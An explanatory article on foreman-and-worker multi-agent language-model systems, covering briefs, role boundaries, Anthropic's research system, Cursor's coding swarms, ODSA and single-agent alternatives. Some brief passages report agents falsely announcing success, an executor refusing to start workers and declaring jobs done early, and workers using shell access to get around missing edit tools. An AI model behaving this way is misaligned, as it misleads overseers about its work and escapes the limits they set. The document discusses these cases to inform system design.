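# Foreman and worker roles in multi-agent language-model systems

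## What a foreman and a worker are

In a foreman-and-worker system, several language models share one job. The foreman keeps track of the overall objective, assigns tasks, reads the workers' reports and decides when the job is done. A worker receives one task, carries it out, usually with tools, and reports back. The foreman and workers can be different models or separate runs of one model with different instructions. Developers build such systems mainly for jobs whose steps nobody can list in advance, such as a change to a large program that may require editing three files or thirty.

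### Models, tools and contexts

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it can only produce text. To let it act, developers wrap it in ordinary program code called a harness. The harness sends the model a request and a list of tools, such as one that opens a file and one that runs a command. If the model's output contains a call to one of these tools, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and runs the model again on the longer text. The cycle ends when the model answers without calling a tool, or when the harness stops it at a limit on rounds or spending. A model in such a cycle is an agent. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop".

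The accumulated text is the model's context, and the model has only this and what it learned in training to work from. The context's maximum length is the context window, which developers count in tokens, roughly pieces of words. Quality can suffer before the window is full. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the finding that models' recall of information from a context gradually becomes less accurate as the context grows. This is a problem for an agent that has opened forty files to find one faulty line, because all forty are still in its context when it starts the repair.

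A worker keeps the forty files out of the foreman's context. The foreman starts a worker as it would call any other tool, by outputting the name of a delegation tool and some text. The harness then starts a second loop with its own context and returns that loop's last message as the result of the call.

### Briefs, reports and checks

A brief is the text that a foreman sends a worker. A full brief sets out the task, its limits, the context and the form of the answer, but many briefs contain less. The template in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) has the overall question, a task number, an instruction and a deliverable, followed by an order to return only what the deliverable specifies. The worker's standing instructions are one sentence, which describes it as a helpful assistant.

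In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the brief is the only content that passes from foreman to worker, so Anthropic tells developers to make sure it includes file paths, error messages and earlier decisions. The worker's context also contains its own standing instructions and tool definitions, among other things. It does not include the foreman's conversation history, tool results or standing instructions, according to documentation on HexDocs for an unofficial version of the same toolkit. The exception is a fork, a worker that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. A fork needs less explanation, but it also starts with any wrong guesses the foreman has already made. The delegation tool printed in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) offers both forms, with one field for a plain-text task and a switch that copies the conversation.

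What comes back is the report, usually a summary and not the full record of the work. Anthropic describes workers that use tens of thousands of tokens on an exploration and return 1,000 to 2,000. *EffGen* (2026), a paper on building agents from small models, puts the arrangement in a formula:

$$r = A_M(\{A_{w_i}(s_i) : i = 1, \dots, k\})$$

Here $s_i$ is worker $i$'s assignment, $A_{w_i}(s_i)$ is the report that worker returns, and $r$ is the final result, which the foreman $A_M$ produces from all $k$ reports. The expression doesn't include the files a worker opened or the commands it ran, which reach the result only to the extent that a report mentions them.

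Any such system has to settle who holds the objective, who does the tasks and who checks the work. The foreman holds the objective by definition, though workers may get a copy, as in the template above, which repeats the overall question in every brief. Workers do most of the tasks, but few designers hand over all of them. In *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), a large model keeps the main coding work and passes investigation, test runs and searches to a small one. Designs vary most in who checks the work. *EffGen* has the foreman control quality as well as plan and combine the results. Other designs use a verifier, a model or program that checks work it neither planned nor produced. In one pattern from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, one model call produces an answer and another evaluates it, in a loop. The verifier can also be a short script. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents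 in Claude Code* includes one that runs the test suite whenever the model is about to end its turn, and sends the model back to work if a test fails.

### A leap-day bug, from complaint to conclusion

In a hypothetical example, a billing program contains a parser that turns typed dates into calendar dates, and a customer complains that it rejects 29 February 2024. A programmer passes the complaint to a foreman and asks for a fix.

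The complaint doesn't make clear whether the parser rejects all leap days or only this one, or where the fault is. The foreman writes two briefs, which two workers can carry out at the same time. The first is to test the parser on 29 February in 1900, 2000, 2020, 2023 and 2024 and report the outcome for each. The second is to find the code that decides how long a month is, and everything else in the program that uses that code. The foreman forbids edits in both briefs.

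The first worker writes a small script, which crashes, and then a corrected one. It reports in five lines that the parser accepted the date in 2000 and rejected it in the other four years. The second worker opens eleven files and reports a single function, which counts a year as a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The worker adds that a module for subscription renewals uses the same function.

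Only the foreman has both reports, and together they are enough to diagnose the bug. A year in the Gregorian calendar is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. So the parser is right about 1900, 2000 and 2023 and wrong about 2020 and 2024, and the faulty function explains all five results.

The foreman now briefs a third worker, this time with permission to edit. The worker's task is to make the function accept 29 February in leap years, add a test for 2024 and change nothing else. It replaces 400 with 4, runs the tests and correctly reports that they pass. But the parser now also accepts 29 February 1900, which did not exist. The five trial dates would have exposed the mistake, but the foreman had not copied them into the brief.

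A fifth model, the verifier, catches the error. It has a fresh context, no permission to edit, and instructions containing the complaint, the calendar rule and the five dates. It runs the parser on the dates and reports that the result for 1900 is wrong. The foreman returns the job to the third worker with the full rule. The verifier runs the dates again and finds all five correct, so the foreman finishes the job and tells the programmer that the renewals module's behaviour has changed too.

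| Party | Its context contains | Its context lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreman | The complaint, its own briefs, every report | The eleven files, the script that crashed, the edited code (unless it opens it) |
| First investigator | The five dates, its scripts and their output | The code search and what it found |
| Second investigator | Its brief and the eleven files | The results for the five dates |
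| Fixing worker | The function, the tests, the order to change it | The five dates, the renewals module |
| Verifier | The complaint, the calendar rule, the five dates, the changed parser | The foreman's diagnosis, the fixing worker's reasons |

No model in the table has the whole record. The harness does (Claude Code stores each worker's transcript in a separate file), but the record has no effect unless somebody loads it into a context. If the foreman had stopped at the third worker's first report, it would have closed the job with the parser still broken, even though what the report said about the tests was true.

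A harness can reduce some of the risk of relying on reports. When a worker in Claude Code reaches its turn limit, the harness marks the output as partial so that the foreman doesn't mistake it for finished work. According to Anthropic, the harness also scans each report for text that imitates its own messages and neutralizes it. Neither measure would have caught an error like the year 1900.

### Three ways to set a role boundary

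The role boundary separates what the foreman may do or decide from what a worker may do or decide. Developers set it through the prompt, the tools and permissions they grant, or the trained weights, and often through a combination of these.

The easiest way to assign a role is through the prompt. A paragraph of standing instructions tells one model to plan and delegate, and another to investigate without changing any files. Gu and Lin credit one short instruction, which reserved the main coding for the large model, with most of the money their system saved and with keeping the small model from losing tasks. But a model may act against its instructions. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the harness determines what it can do.

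Tools and permissions restrict a model more strictly, because it cannot call a tool that the harness has not given it. Claude Code includes a code-exploration worker that has no tools for writing or editing files. The foreman can be restricted in the same way. *What Is the Foreman in a Software Factory?*, a page by Warp, which sells software for running coding agents, recommends giving the foreman tools for routing work but no permission to edit or merge code.

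However, workers can get around these limits, usually through the command line. A worker with no editing tool can still change files if it can run shell commands, as Anthropic notes about one of its own sample configurations. In the leap-day job, an investigator with shell access could overwrite the parser despite its brief. Rules that block particular commands help only partly, because they match the text of a command and the same program can often be started another way. Course slides from UT Austin therefore place the firm boundary in the operating system, which enforces file and network limits even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

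The third means is training. A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in large models, that determine its output for a given context, and further training can push them towards one role. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example inputs with the outputs they want, such as complaints paired with good briefs, and adjust the weights until the model produces similar outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Either kind of training can use a low-rank adapter, a small addition that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the addition is the product of two thin matrices, which at rank 8 hold about 65,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in the original. One copy of a model can carry a foreman adapter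 and a worker adapter, and the harness switches between them. If a single trained model plays both roles without adapters, the roles are said to have shared weights, and they differ only in their prompts and tools.

Anthropic documents a case that involves all three means. Claude Opus 5 itself tends to start workers more readily than earlier Claude models. By default, Claude Code adds an instruction to the prompt that Opus 5 should not delegate unless asked. Anthropic cautions that such an instruction only steers the model, and advises developers to also set hard caps on how deeply workers may start workers of their own, how many run at once and how much the whole query may cost.

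### Ancestry and names

The division is much older than language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of processors in which a "manager" announces a task, idle processors bid for it, and the winning "contractor" carries it out and sends interim and final reports. These roles were temporary. A processor could manage one task while working as contractor on another, and a contractor could split its task and hand the pieces on. Language-model versions appeared as soon as models could use tools with some success. One of the agents in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) was a GPT-4 model that could delegate to new subagents, each with a fresh context. *S-Agents* (2024) put a "root agent" in command of "leaf agents" in a game world. It reports that without a strict hierarchy, a leaf agent told to make a wooden pickaxe passed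 the order to another leaf agent, which did the same, and production stopped. In a tree with one leader, the agent made the pickaxe. In December 2024 Anthropic described the pattern under the name "orchestrator-workers", in which a central model breaks down a task at run time, delegates the parts and combines the results. The sample code in Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024) did less. Its foreman wrote the briefs but never read the reports, the only check was that a worker's reply was not empty, and combining the results was left as a suggestion for the reader.

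The foreman role has several names. Warp takes "foreman" from manufacturing and lists lead agent, supervisor and orchestrator as synonyms. *EffGen* calls the role a manager, *Natural Language Processing* (2026) a supervisor or coordinator, and *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) an organizer. Workers are also called subagents and executors. The foreman's duties vary even among sources that use the word. Warp's foreman decides and routes, and never executes. In a set of instructions named Foreman on skills.sh, the foreman plans the job, writes the briefs and inspects the result, but also writes the hardest pieces of code itself.

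## The case for separating the foreman from the workers

An agent that does a long job alone has to hold the objective, its place in the job and the details of the current step in one growing context. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin, an engineer at the AI code editor company Cursor, thinks this is why such agents drift. They either focus on the current step and lose sight of the larger aim, or keep the aim in view and do the step worse. In his design, the foreman never writes code and the workers never plan, so neither fills its context with the other's work.

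Delegating reading to workers saves room in the foreman's context. Suppose a question requires reading 50,000 tokens about each of ten companies. A single agent would accumulate 500,000 tokens. With one worker per company, each worker would hold about 50,000 tokens, and ten reports of 2,000 tokens would add only 20,000 to the foreman's context. The workers can also read at the same time, so the reading takes about as long as the slowest worker needs.

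Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) adds that separate workers make a search less dependent on its early steps, since a poor lead in one worker's context doesn't influence the others. Lin also argues that separation saves money, because only a few moments in a large job need the best available model, chiefly the first division of the work and the main design decisions. A developer can pay for an expensive foreman at those moments and use cheap workers for everything else.

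### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025, Anthropic described the Research feature of its Claude product, which answers open-ended questions by searching the web and a user's documents. A foreman, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, receives the user's question and plans an approach. It saves the plan outside its context, because the harness cuts off a context that exceeds 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then starts workers, typically three to five at once, each with its own research task.

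After each search, a worker considers what is still missing and adjusts its next query. When the whole batch has reported, the foreman combines the findings and decides whether to start more workers or change the plan. Once the foreman has enough information, the harness passes everything to a separate citation agent, which finds the place in the sources that supports each claim. The foreman cannot redirect a worker in the middle of a search, and one slow worker delays the whole batch. Anthropic nevertheless says that running workers in parallel, and letting each worker make several tool calls at once, cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

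On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 foreman with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Both were current models in mid-2025. Anthropic published this relative gain without the underlying scores or the number of questions. In its example, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent failed after slow, sequential searches, while the foreman divided the task among workers and the system found the answers. Few questions suit workers better, because each company's board can be looked up independently.

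Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to using more tokens. In its data, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the foreman and its workers together use nearly four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%.

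The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of role separation, since the comparison changed the roles, the number of contexts and the token budget all at once. Anthropic did not publish a run in which the single agent also got four times the tokens. A defender of the design can answer that one agent could not have used the extra tokens well, because they would have overflowed its context or degraded its recall, and that workers are the practical way to use a large token budget on one question. This is plausible for the board-members question, but it only supports having many contexts and gives no reason to keep the foreman out of the searching. Researchers have since tested this argument by holding token budgets equal, and their results are part of the case against using a model as foreman.

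More recent models show smaller gaps, though on a different test. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports BrowseComp scores of 83.73% for its best single-agent configuration and 86.57% for a multi-agent one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports 74.01% and 82.07%. Anthropic corrected these figures to exclude answers that the models had reached in unintended ways. A score of 84% leaves little room for improvement, so these results don't prove that foremen have become less useful. But they do show that a single agent can answer most of the questions on a test that Anthropic used in 2025 to explain why multi-agent systems work.

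Although Anthropic argued for separating the foreman from the workers, in 2025 it considered the design a poor fit for jobs in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, such as most programming.

### Cursor's coding agents

Cursor tried the design on programming anyway, at a much larger scale. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes experiments with hundreds of agents working on one program, mainly a web browser written from scratch. The experiments began with a single agent. Lin's later and fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, reports that a Claude Opus 4.5 agent lost track of what it was doing and often stopped to announce success when it was far from finished.

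The first multi-agent version had no foreman. Every agent had the same role and used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and record progress. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor added a lock, which lets only one agent change the file until that agent releases it. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents completed about as much work as one to three. Cursor then replaced the lock with a harness check that rejected any change based on an outdated copy of the file. This reduced the waiting, but agents still picked small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts or the browser as a whole.

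Cursor then divided the roles. A planner set out the approach, an executor was responsible for carrying it out and started workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. Most of the coordination problems went away. However, every cycle lasted until its slowest worker finished, and a plan made entirely in advance could not adapt to what the workers discovered.

Cursor merged the planner into the executor, and removed the judge because agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The executor now had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the job was done. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself, refuse to start more than a few workers and declare the job finished too early. Lin attributes these failures to the executor having too many roles at once.

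The final design separates planners from workers more strictly than before. A root planner is responsible for the whole objective and writes no code. It can delegate part of its scope to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, edits its own copy of the program and has no information about the larger system. It sends back a single report describing its work, any concerns and any departures from the task. The planner receives this report even if it has judged its own work finished, and may start working again in response.

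This history is better evidence about roles than Anthropic's 90.2% figure, because the failed designs also had many agents and plenty of tokens. Twenty equal agents could use as many tokens as twenty workers under a planner, yet they stalled. The combined executor also had workers, and its failures were related to its combined duties. But Lin gives no scores for the abandoned designs, and Cursor was rewriting its prompts throughout. Lin estimates that the prompts mattered more than either the harness or the models.

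Cursor also learned that a role can do harm. It had placed an agent called an integrator between the workers and the shared program to check quality and resolve merge conflicts, which are clashes between two agents' edits to the same code. Hundreds of workers had to go through this one agent. Cursor removed it, and in January Lin wrote that workers could already handle conflicts themselves. By July he wrote that workers are bad at it and tend to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor now sends each conflict to a neutral agent. The reversal may be due to the swarm's faster rate of work, which had risen from about 1,000 saved changes, or commits, an hour to about 1,000 a second.

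### Doubts about the browser

Cursor's main evidence was the browser, called FastRender. Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code did not compile, meaning it could not be turned into a program that runs. The latest version produced 34 errors, and none of the previous 100 commits compiled cleanly either.

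Some of this was deliberate, because Cursor chose to accept a low, steady error rate. When it had required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. But Lin also concluded that such a system needs a cleaned-up copy before release, and at first the public didn't have one.

Cursor repaired the build within days. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a comment on Lin's post, Willison (2026) followed the new instructions and got a working window that showed legible, mostly correct pages with obvious display faults. Lin told Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents had run at once at the peak and that most commits had caused no conflict. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was off because the agents had chosen to disable it while its engine was incomplete.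 They had also used outside libraries for parts they were perhaps meant to write, including one that calculates page layouts. Lin blamed his instructions, which had not said what the agents must build themselves.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 stars for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees, and estimated that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star program. The firm also cited an estimate that the experiment used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would cost several million dollars at list prices. Cursor never presented FastRender as a finished product. Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026) reported that Cursor's chief executive wrote that it "kind of works". Lin later conceded that it fell far short of polished software.

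The critic embedding-shapes later built a rival to FastRender. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that a single agent wrote it in three days, using 20,000 lines of code and no outside Rust libraries. The browser displayed Willison's site well apart from a missing image. This weakens any claim that a basic browser needs thousands of agents. It is less evidence against separate roles, because a skilled programmer directed the agent and so did much of what a foreman would do, whereas FastRender's agents had no human guidance during a run.

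### Rebuilding SQLite, and the price of judgement

In July 2026 Lin reported Cursor's next test, in which agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or internet access. Cursor graded each rebuild by the share of queries it answered correctly in a test suite of millions, which was kept from the agents. After four hours, a redesigned swarm scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models, and the older swarm scored between 11% and 77%.

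Both swarms had planners and workers, so role separation can't explain the difference. With Grok 4.5 in both roles, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new one's rate, and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. It also built three separate SQL packages because planners with no information about each other had started the same work. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. For the new swarm, Cursor had planners make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, barred them from assigning the same decision to two branches, and had them record their decisions in shared documents. It also added several kinds of review. A foreman that divides the work badly can evidently waste much of its workers' effort.

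The same runs are the best evidence for the cost argument. With Claude Opus 4.8 planning and Composer 2.5, Cursor's inexpensive model, doing the work, the job cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, it cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. All the graded mixes under the new harness eventually passed the whole suite. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives two more costs from Cursor's chart, $5,153 for a run that used only Opus 4.8 and $20,057 for one that used only Claude Fable 5. Replacing the workers with Composer cut the Fable cost to $2,234. But Cursor graded the Opus-only and Fable-only runs informally and draws no conclusions about their quality.

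These savings don't show that a weak worker is good enough, because Composer 2.5 scores about as well on benchmarks as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It costs only $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. The runs also differed in token use, with 14.7 billion tokens in the GPT-5.5 run and 2.6 billion in the Opus and Composer run. The figures do support the claim that a foreman's judgement can account for much of the cost even when it is a small part of the work. Opus produced a small fraction of the tokens in its run with Composer but accounted for about two-thirds of the cost.

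### ODSA, where the foreman never solves the problem

Neither company compared its system with a simpler method at the same cost. *ODSA* (Orchestrated Discovery and Self-Aggregation; Meng and Zhang, 2026) made that comparison for a system whose foreman takes no part in solving the problem. Every worker gets the whole problem rather than a piece of it, and the foreman decides how many attempts to run, which approaches they should take and when to stop.

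The foreman starts with the problem in its context and can take three actions. "Discover" starts a worker that solves the problem from scratch using an approach the foreman names. "Compare" gives a worker several earlier solutions to use as leads while it works through the problem itself. The worker may write a new solution if all of them look wrong. "Accept" proposes one solution as final and starts a verifier that is told to assume the solution is wrong and look for the reason. If the verifier can't refute it, the job ends with that solution. Otherwise the verifier writes a corrected one, which joins the list of candidates, and the foreman continues. The foreman can run several discoveries and comparisons in the same turn, and it receives their results together in its next message.

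The foreman can make 20 worker calls. After that it can only accept, though a dispute by the verifier restores the full 20. To prevent endless disputes, the harness treats the fifth acceptance as final and does not check it.

Meng and Zhang instruct the foreman not to solve problems itself, and the harness rejects any reply that isn't a list of actions. On short-answer problems, an extra model call also condenses each worker's reasoning to numbered steps before the foreman sees it, partly because a foreman with full derivations in its context would start solving the problem again. On programming problems, the foreman sees each complete program.

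Meng and Zhang used 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, and 50 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The exam questions had no images and came from a subset whose wording and answers had passed an audit. Meng and Zhang used a separate model to check the exam answers against the correct ones, and LiveCodeBench's own tests to check the programs. They ran everything three times with each of three models. One model played every role within a run, so no gain could come from a stronger foreman or verifier.

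They gave most of the rival methods about the same money per problem as ODSA. Iterated Self-Refine has the model criticise and rewrite its own answer over several rounds. Majority voting takes the most common of many independent answers. Best-of-N uses one more model call to choose among the answers. In GSA (generative self-aggregation), that extra call reads all the attempts and writes a new answer, using the same prompt as ODSA's comparison worker. None of these methods has a foreman. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, where HLE is the exam and LCB is LiveCodeBench.

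| Method | Gemma 4 31B, HLE | GPT-OSS-120B, HLE | DeepSeek V4 Flash, HLE | Gemma 4 31B, LCB | GPT-OSS-120B, LCB | DeepSeek V4 Flash, LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 42.7 | 45.3 | 62.0 | 81.3 | 86.7 | 98.7 |
| Iterated Self-Refine | 54.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 95.3 |
| Majority voting | 44.7 | 49.3 | 65.3 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Best-of-N | 37.3 | 53.3 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 88.0 | 99.3 |
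| GSA | 60.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 98.7 |
| ODSA | 60.7 | 50.0 | 75.3 | 95.3 | 90.0 | 99.3 |

ODSA beats one direct call by 9.0 points on average, but it costs 9 to 22 times as much. GSA gains 7.4 points for about the same money as ODSA. Most of the improvement is therefore available without a foreman, and ODSA's additions to GSA contribute about 1.6 points. That is less than the two points each question counts for in a set of 50, and ODSA's scores typically varied by one to four points between runs. ODSA is steadier than most of the other methods. It is never more than 3.3 points behind the best method in any column, though GSA is never more than 6.0 behind.

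Meng and Zhang locate ODSA's advantage in what they call conversion, the probability of returning a correct answer when at least one of the candidates is correct:

$$\text{conversion} = \Pr[\text{final answer correct} \mid \text{some candidate correct}]$$

On the exam, ODSA's conversion is 81% to 82% with all three models, higher than any rival's. With GPT-OSS, GSA's conversion is 73%, but its accuracy is higher than ODSA's. Since the final answer is always one of the candidates, accuracy is conversion multiplied by the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. Dividing the published average accuracy by conversion gives a share of roughly 62% for ODSA and 72% for GSA. ODSA was therefore better at choosing a correct candidate but had one less often, and the ODSA paper accordingly names wider discovery as a next step.

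The foreman's choice of approaches didn't clearly help either. In one variant, Meng and Zhang stopped the foreman from naming approaches, so each new worker got only the problem. On the exam, accuracy stayed the same with Gemma, fell by 3.3 points with DeepSeek and rose by 7.3 with GPT-OSS. None of the variants lets the foreman answer the problem itself. Meng and Zhang cite ATLAS, whose foreman starts fresh solvers and then writes the final answer, but they don't test it against ODSA, so their results don't show whether forbidding the foreman to solve the problem made any difference.

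## The case against a model as foreman: one agent or a program in charge

Information can get lost in any brief or report. In the leap-day job, the fixing worker broke the 29 February 1900 case because the foreman had left five dates out of the worker's brief. Because of failures like this, some critics of the foreman would keep the whole job in a single agent, so there is nothing to hand over. Others would keep the separate model calls but let an ordinary program decide their order and when to stop.

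### One agent with one continuous context

The best-known argument for a single agent comes from Cognition, which develops the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagined a foreman that has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The foreman asks one worker for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that can move up and down. The first worker misunderstands the request and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. The foreman then has to join two pieces that don't fit.

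Yan argued that copying the user's request into both briefs would not be enough. Before a real foreman divides a job, it has probably exchanged several messages with the user and called tools to work out how to split it, and any detail from that history can change what a brief means. Yan therefore wanted agents to share the full record of their work. Even then, two workers that start with the same record can produce a bird and a background in clashing styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. Each action involves small, unstated decisions, and decisions made in parallel can conflict.

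A single agent avoids both problems by making its decisions one after another in one context. Yan advised developers to rule out, by default, any design that doesn't share context or that lets decisions conflict. For jobs that outgrow the context window, he suggested using a second model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition had fine-tuned a small model to do this. But compression can leave out a detail that matters later, just as a report can, and Yan conceded that it is hard to get right.

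His best practical example is a method that many coding tools used in 2024. Large models were bad at producing correctly formatted edits, so developers had them describe each change in words, and a small model rewrote the file from the description. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous descriptions and made the wrong edit. By 2025, it was more common for one model to decide on the edit and make it in a single action.

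Neubig, in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, also objects that fixed roles can leave an agent without the tools it needs. Neubig works on OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, and wrote when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were current models. His example is CodeR, which has a manager and separate agents to reproduce the bug, locate the fault, edit the code and verify the fix. The verifier can't search for files to confirm its verdict, because only the fault-locating agent has the search tools. OpenHands instead gave one agent general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web, and combined all the instructions into one long prompt. This costs more per call and can distract the model. Neubig still favoured several agents where one of them has privileged information or where they act for different people.

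Yan and Neubig both argue from experience and give no measurements. Both also write for developers of single-agent products.

### A test at equal thinking budgets

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela of Stanford University turn the point about lost context into a theorem and then test it. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context available to a single agent, and $M$ the messages that agents in a multi-agent system pass on. If the agents compute $M$ from $C$, then

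$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result according to which processing data cannot add information about its source. It has a consequence for errors. Suppose somebody has a good method for guessing the answer from the messages. An agent with the full context could write the same messages for itself and then apply the same method, so it would be right equally often. If $P_e$ is the lowest error rate that any method can achieve,

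$$P_e(C) \leq P_e(M)$$

The theorem concerns the best possible use of each context, and real models fall short of that. Tran and Kiela model the shortfall by replacing $C$ with a degraded version. The inequality doesn't determine whether the degraded context or the messages contain more information about the answer, so several agents can outperform a single agent that uses its context badly enough. The theorem also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside $C$, but workers that search the web bring in new material. A single agent could match them only by reading all of that material too, which would fill up its context.

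The experiment used multi-hop questions, which require several facts that build on one another. Some came from a set called FRAMES, and the rest were the questions in another set, MuSiQue, that need four steps. Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025, without tools. They capped the number of thinking tokens, meaning tokens spent on intermediate reasoning, and left prompts and final answers out of the count. The single agent got the whole budget for one call. The multi-agent designs split it among their workers:

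- In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into ordered steps. One worker does each step and passes its result on, and a final call combines the results.
- In the subtask design, a planner divides the question into roughly independent parts for workers to solve in parallel.
- In the roles design, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each receive the whole question.
- In the debate design, two agents answer the whole question and criticise each other's answers.
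- In the ensemble design, several workers answer the whole question and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtask | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
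| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent has the highest average at every budget except 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela disregard because it is too small for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, though, three of the other designs are within 0.6 points of it, and in all three the workers receive the whole question. The two designs that remain clearly behind, in which a planner divides the question, are the closest to a foreman with workers. The subtask design was bound to struggle with four-step questions, since the later steps depend on the earlier ones. The sequential design follows that order and still finishes 3.9 points behind.

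The averages obscure some cases in which several agents did better than one. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 5,000-token budget, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. A prompt that asked the single agent to consider ambiguities before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so part of the gap came from the single agent stopping its reasoning early. The token budgets also didn't give the single agent an advantage in tokens actually used. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 1,000-token budget, it used about half as many thinking tokens as the sequential design.

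Tran and Kiela also compared individual answers to 1,175 MuSiQue questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential design was right on 72. The sequential design considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. That sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often it drifted from the question. In 23 cases, its reasoning included the correct answer but its final answer did not.

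To find out when several agents outperform one, the researchers damaged the context given to Qwen3-30B. The sequential design clearly beat the single agent when they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, and it also won when they masked 70%. When they replaced or masked only 30%, the single agent did better. Deleting tokens never gave the sequential design a clear lead. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't remove it, which counts against the argument that workers are needed to keep clutter out of a context. However, a few added sentences are a milder test than the forty open files of a real coding job.

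The study strengthens the suspicion that extra tokens explain much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain from 2025. It can't confirm that suspicion, because Anthropic's workers searched the web in parallel, while the models in the study had no tools.

### Folding workers back into the main agent

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026), by Diane Sarkis, advises many of the company's business customers to use fewer workers. It recommends a single agent with skills, which are sets of instructions that the agent loads only when needed. In comparisons across several companies' systems, this design frequently produced better results than one enormous prompt or a foreman with specialist workers, often at lower cost and with less delay.

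One company had about a dozen specialist agents behind a single customer-facing agent. The company struggled to keep their tone consistent, and the handovers made the customer-facing agent slow. Sarkis thinks such systems often copy the company's organisation chart, with a worker for each team. Other designs had a classifier to sort requests, then a fixed series of reasoning steps, with a foreman on top. Anthropic usually advised that current models no longer needed most of this structure, and that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most cases.

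KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of the advice, adds that one customer measured about twice the speed after the change. It also describes how Anthropic wants developers to make the change:

1. Collect about ten sample tasks with known good results.
2. Begin with specialists that wait for each other's results or use the same data.
3. Let the main agent call them as tools, which gives a baseline for comparison.
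4. Fold them in one at a time, and after each step check which individual tasks now fail.

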